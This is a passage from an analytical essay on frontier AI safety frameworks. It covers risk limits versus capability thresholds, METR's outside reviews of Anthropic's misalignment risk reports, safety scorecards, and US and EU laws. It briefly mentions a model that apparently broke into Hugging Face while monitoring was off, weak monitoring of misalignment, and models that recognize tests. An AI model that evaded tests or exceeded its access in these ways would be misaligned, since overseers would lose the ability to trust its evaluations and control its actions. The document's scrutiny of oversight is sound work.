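A company could also choose estimates that let it meet the risk target. In the invented example, lowering each of the four factors by 44% would cut the expected deaths to a tenth, and each change would look defensible on its own. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors each estimate one step of the attack, so that nobody controls the total. Capability thresholds have a similar weakness, since a company can interpret "meaningful" in its own favor. But a critic can dispute a published estimate of 50 groups much more easily than a bare statement that the help was not meaningful.

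The nuclear industry's experience supports this point. Keller and Modarres, quoted by SaferAI, write that probabilistic risk assessment forced plant operators to "write down all of the assumptions involved in reactor operation". Reviewers could then challenge those assumptions one by one.

The remaining argument for numbers is moral. A company that releases the model in the invented example accepts 800 more expected deaths a year, whether or not anyone has done the calculation. Declining to state a limit doesn't reduce that number, and it leaves the public unable to object to it. This is a reason for the company to disclose what it believes about the risk, but disclosure would not make the estimate accurate enough to decide a release automatically.

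### Using numbers to set the threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend using a limit on risk to set capability thresholds. The company or its regulator first sets the limit, then models the routes to harm and works out how capable an AI model would have to be to exceed the limit. This level becomes the capability threshold. The company then tests each new model against the threshold, so nobody has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe as a release date approaches.

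The NRC has used its safety goals in a similar way. According to NRC documents, it told its staff to aim for the goals when writing regulations, but "not to make specific licensing decisions" with them.

In the invented example, suppose the limit is 100 additional deaths a year and the model affects only the chance that an attempt succeeds. With five attempts a year and 20,000 deaths per success, each increase of 0.1 percentage points in the success rate adds 100 deaths a year. The threshold is therefore a model that doubles the success rate, from 0.1% to 0.2%. If laboratory work is one step in a chain and the other steps stay the same, doubling its success rate doubles the overall rate. A company could test for that laboratory improvement in a trial with volunteers, but it would need more than 400 people per group to have a good chance of detecting an increase from 5% to 10%.

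The uncertainty remains, but it now affects where the company puts the threshold. If there are really 50 attempts a year, a rise from 0.1% to 0.11% is already too much. The company would have to choose one of these levels or one in between, and Raman and colleagues' margin of safety would favor the stricter level. The advantage is that people can debate this choice in public before the company knows how its next model will perform.

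Righetti's scenario, which includes a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of graduates who can make the virus, could supply a threshold of this kind. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI did no better on the core tasks than those without. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for the difference between their success rates runs from about −9 to +6 points, which excludes a ten-point increase. The trial's tasks and participants don't match Righetti's scenario exactly, but on this evidence the models of mid-2025 fell short of the threshold. This conclusion depends on choosing ten points as the threshold, but it doesn't require an estimate of the number of terrorists.

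Anterola and colleagues also settled on a capability threshold for cyberattacks. Their lowest proposed level applies to any model that can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network using at most 100 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. The researchers say this threshold would stay the same even if their dollar estimates changed, so they use the risk model to explain why the ability matters, not to set the level.

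Their rule is meant to avoid relying on one lucky attempt, but a technical flaw lets a single success satisfy it. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, which is always true after one success with the type of interval they chose. For one success in ten attempts, the lower end is about 0.25%. Requiring at least two or three successes, or a lower end above some small positive figure, would do what they intended.

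A threshold set this way can also become outdated even if the company's models don't change. If the number of groups planning attacks doubles, the same ability causes twice as many deaths. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to keep estimating the risk directly as a second check. If the estimate exceeds the limit while the model is still below its capability threshold, the company might have to inform its board or a regulator, or run further tests before going ahead.

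## Checking a lab's threshold decision from outside

A company's own staff decide whether a model has reached a threshold, regardless of whether the threshold is stated as a capability or a probability. Outsiders can check that decision only with what the company publishes, shows to a reviewer or must disclose by law.

### What an outsider needs to know

To check a threshold decision, outsiders first need to know which wording of the policy was in force. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. It notes in its August Risk Report that the thresholds for AI research and for new weapons had both changed since the previous report, so the two reports' conclusions are based on different thresholds. Outsiders also need to know which model the decision concerns. In its section headings, Anthropic calls one of the main models only "Model 2", presumably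 because it was unreleased.

Outsiders can learn little from test scores unless they know the cut-offs and can tell that the company chose them before seeing the scores. Medical researchers address a similar problem by registering what they will measure before a trial starts. An AI company could deposit its cut-offs with an outside body before testing, even if they are too sensitive to publish. Outsiders also need elicitation details, such as token limits, tools and refusals.

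Internal dissent is harder to discover. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously and updates its board on such reports every quarter. If a report is confirmed and involves a material safety risk, the company "may" also tell the public. But a biologist who thinks a model has crossed a threshold isn't reporting a breach, so the disagreement might never enter this process. Anthropic does promise not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

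Readers also need to know what the company left out, and why. Anthropic allows redactions for legal reasons and to protect public safety, privacy and trade secrets. It discloses each one, usually with a brief reason. Readers can usually follow the argument without the name of a pathogen, but not without the main results. In its November study of Anthropic's research, METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

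### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Anthropic requires an outside review only for a "significantly redacted" Risk Report that covers a model over its threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if its public version omits so much important information that someone reading only that version couldn't meaningfully assess whether to agree with the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can make that judgment.

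A heavily redacted report on a model that helps novices make biological weapons therefore doesn't need outside review if the model is below the research threshold. The trust can request a review of any report, but the review may be private.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers, after consulting its board and with the trust's approval. They must know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead, and they need incentives to be candid, which excludes teams that depend entirely on work from AI companies. The reviewing organization, the individual reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company.

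The reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust receive it, redacted only where the law or the protection of legal rights requires it. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, and can publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. But Anthropic may give different sections to different reviewers, so possibly no outsider will have judged the whole argument.

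The reviewers also can't block the decision. They get the report at about the same time as the board, so their review may begin after Anthropic's executives have decided. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures but not whether its conclusions were right, so the company could publish weak reports on time and still pass.

### METR's review of October 2026

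METR has done several of these reviews, and some have led Anthropic to revise its text. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and reviewed it again after Anthropic had changed it by 3 March. METR also reviewed two versions of the February report's section on automated research, and recommends reading its review of the original. This is good advice because a corrected version doesn't show how good the reasoning was when the company first relied on it, although the company deserves credit for correcting it.

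The most informative review so far is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examines Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July 2026. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions.

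METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers agreed because they judged the models too weak to cause a catastrophe. This limits how long their conclusion holds, because stronger models will follow, whereas good safeguards might still work on those models. The report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and the review came out 97 days later, after Anthropic had already tested Claude Mythos 5.1.

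Doubts about the methods weaken the finding of low risk even for the older models. Suppose an observer initially sees a 20% chance that the risk is higher than "low". If the methods would give a "low" result 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is higher, that result reduces the 20% chance only to about 14%. If the methods gave a "low" result only 5% of the time when the risk is higher, the same result would reduce it to 1.3%.

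The review also shows why redactions matter. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers who assumed the missing passages resembled the published ones would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature because companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute. She has a point, since METR could agree that the risk is "low" and still find the argument for it inadequate, partly because nobody has agreed on what evidence would show that the risk is not low.

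### Whether the reviewers are independent enough

Anthropic has since given METR better access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six METR evaluators can publish their conclusions without a veto. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

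The blogger SE Gyges thinks this arrangement is close to worthless. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes roughly these objections:

- METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them.
- It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which could be worth millions of dollars.
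- Part of its funding traces back to a grantmaker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.
- It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
- Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, which a bank can't do to its government supervisor.

The last objection is the hardest to answer, because a reviewer the lab can dismiss has a reason to soften its criticism. The others are less serious than they look. METR has published severe criticism of Anthropic's evidence, and a small team can check one argument thoroughly even if it can't watch a whole company. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in May, October and November, and that agreement does little to show whether METR was right or too lenient. Reviews by people without these ties would help to answer that question.

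Comparing companies would help too. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that no company's redactions removed anything important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

### What scorecards measure

Outsiders can grade companies' safety frameworks without confidential access, and several groups do. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that in July 2025 SaferAI used 65 criteria to assess the frameworks companies had published that year. A framework gets 0% for a principle it doesn't mention and 100% if its measures are exemplary.

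*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), by current and former SaferAI staff, scores twelve companies. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so most of them could improve a lot by adopting practices already in use. The study also finds that many commitments are too vague for outsiders to predict what a company will do or to determine afterwards whether it did what it promised.

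In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), experts grade companies on their frameworks and on other matters such as governance, transparency and documented harms. They use the American school scale, on which an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F.

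Anthropic leads both rankings, but the scores measure different things and may not apply to the policies now in force. Anthropic's 34% score predates the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, so it is probably for version 2.2. It is weak evidence about the current policy, which has different safeguards and promises. OpenAI's April 2025 framework was still in force a year and a half later, so its December 2025 score remains relevant.

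A total score can also hide the part that matters most for a particular decision. If SaferAI's 65 criteria counted equally, a company with no usable capability thresholds might lose only a few points. A well-written framework also doesn't show that the company follows it. Grading a document could not have revealed that OpenAI's monitoring wasn't running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. eWeek cautions that the index doesn't certify how safely any model performs in use.

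### What the law requires

Several laws now oblige developers to have thresholds, but none of them specifies how capable a model must be to need stronger safeguards:

| Law | What it requires | Numbers it contains | Who words the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Measurable tiers of risk and a decision on whether each risk is acceptable | 10<sup>25</sup> training operations | The developer, which has to justify it to the EU's AI Office |
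| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A public framework that explains the developer's thresholds | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A public framework, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | The developer |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Similar size limits | The developer |

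The European code of practice, published in July 2025, is the most demanding about thresholds. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign must define risk tiers by capability, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and can add probability estimates. They must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty. They may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, though the code doesn't set the acceptable level.

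The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice specifies four dangers that every signatory must assess: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework and Anthropic dropped cyberattacks, but both have signed the code, so they must still assess manipulation and cyberattacks under it.

California's SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

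These numbers measure the severity of the harm but not its likelihood, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of 60 deaths might or might not be "material". The law's definition still covers far smaller disasters than OpenAI's "severe harm". On its lowest reading, OpenAI's threshold is 2,000 casualties or $200 billion in damage, which is still 40 times the law's threshold for casualties and 200 times its threshold for damage.

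SB 53 requires a developer to describe its assessments, avoid misleading statements and follow its own published framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't automatically require a developer that finds a catastrophic risk to stop. The law makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is easier to comply with.

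Companies can also keep their voluntary policies separate from the documents that bind them, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its main policy and contains nothing binding on models used inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. An outsider who finds a company departing from a commitment in its voluntary policy should therefore check whether the binding document contains the same commitment.

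New York came closest to restricting releases. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but later amendments removed the ban. The final law resembles California's but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's law as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The auditors will probably check each company against its own framework. If so, they could find that a company had broken its commitments, but could do little to show that it had set a threshold too high.

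### A checklist for reading a determination

1. Which model does the decision cover, and which version of the threshold did the company apply to it?
2. Did the company rule the threshold out, or did it only fail to show that the model had crossed it?
3. Did it publish the cut-offs next to the scores, and fix them before testing?
4. Did the testers work as hard as the attacker in the threat model would, and were scores still rising when they stopped?
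5. If the company calls the risk low, is that because the model is weak, because the safeguards are strong or because the model behaved well in tests? A better model can undermine the first reason, a jailbreak the second, and a model that recognizes tests the third.
6. What result would have changed the decision?
7. Did any specialist disagree, and on what grounds?
8. What did the company redact, and has someone whom it can't easily dismiss seen the missing evidence?
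9. Did the decision go against the company's commercial interest?
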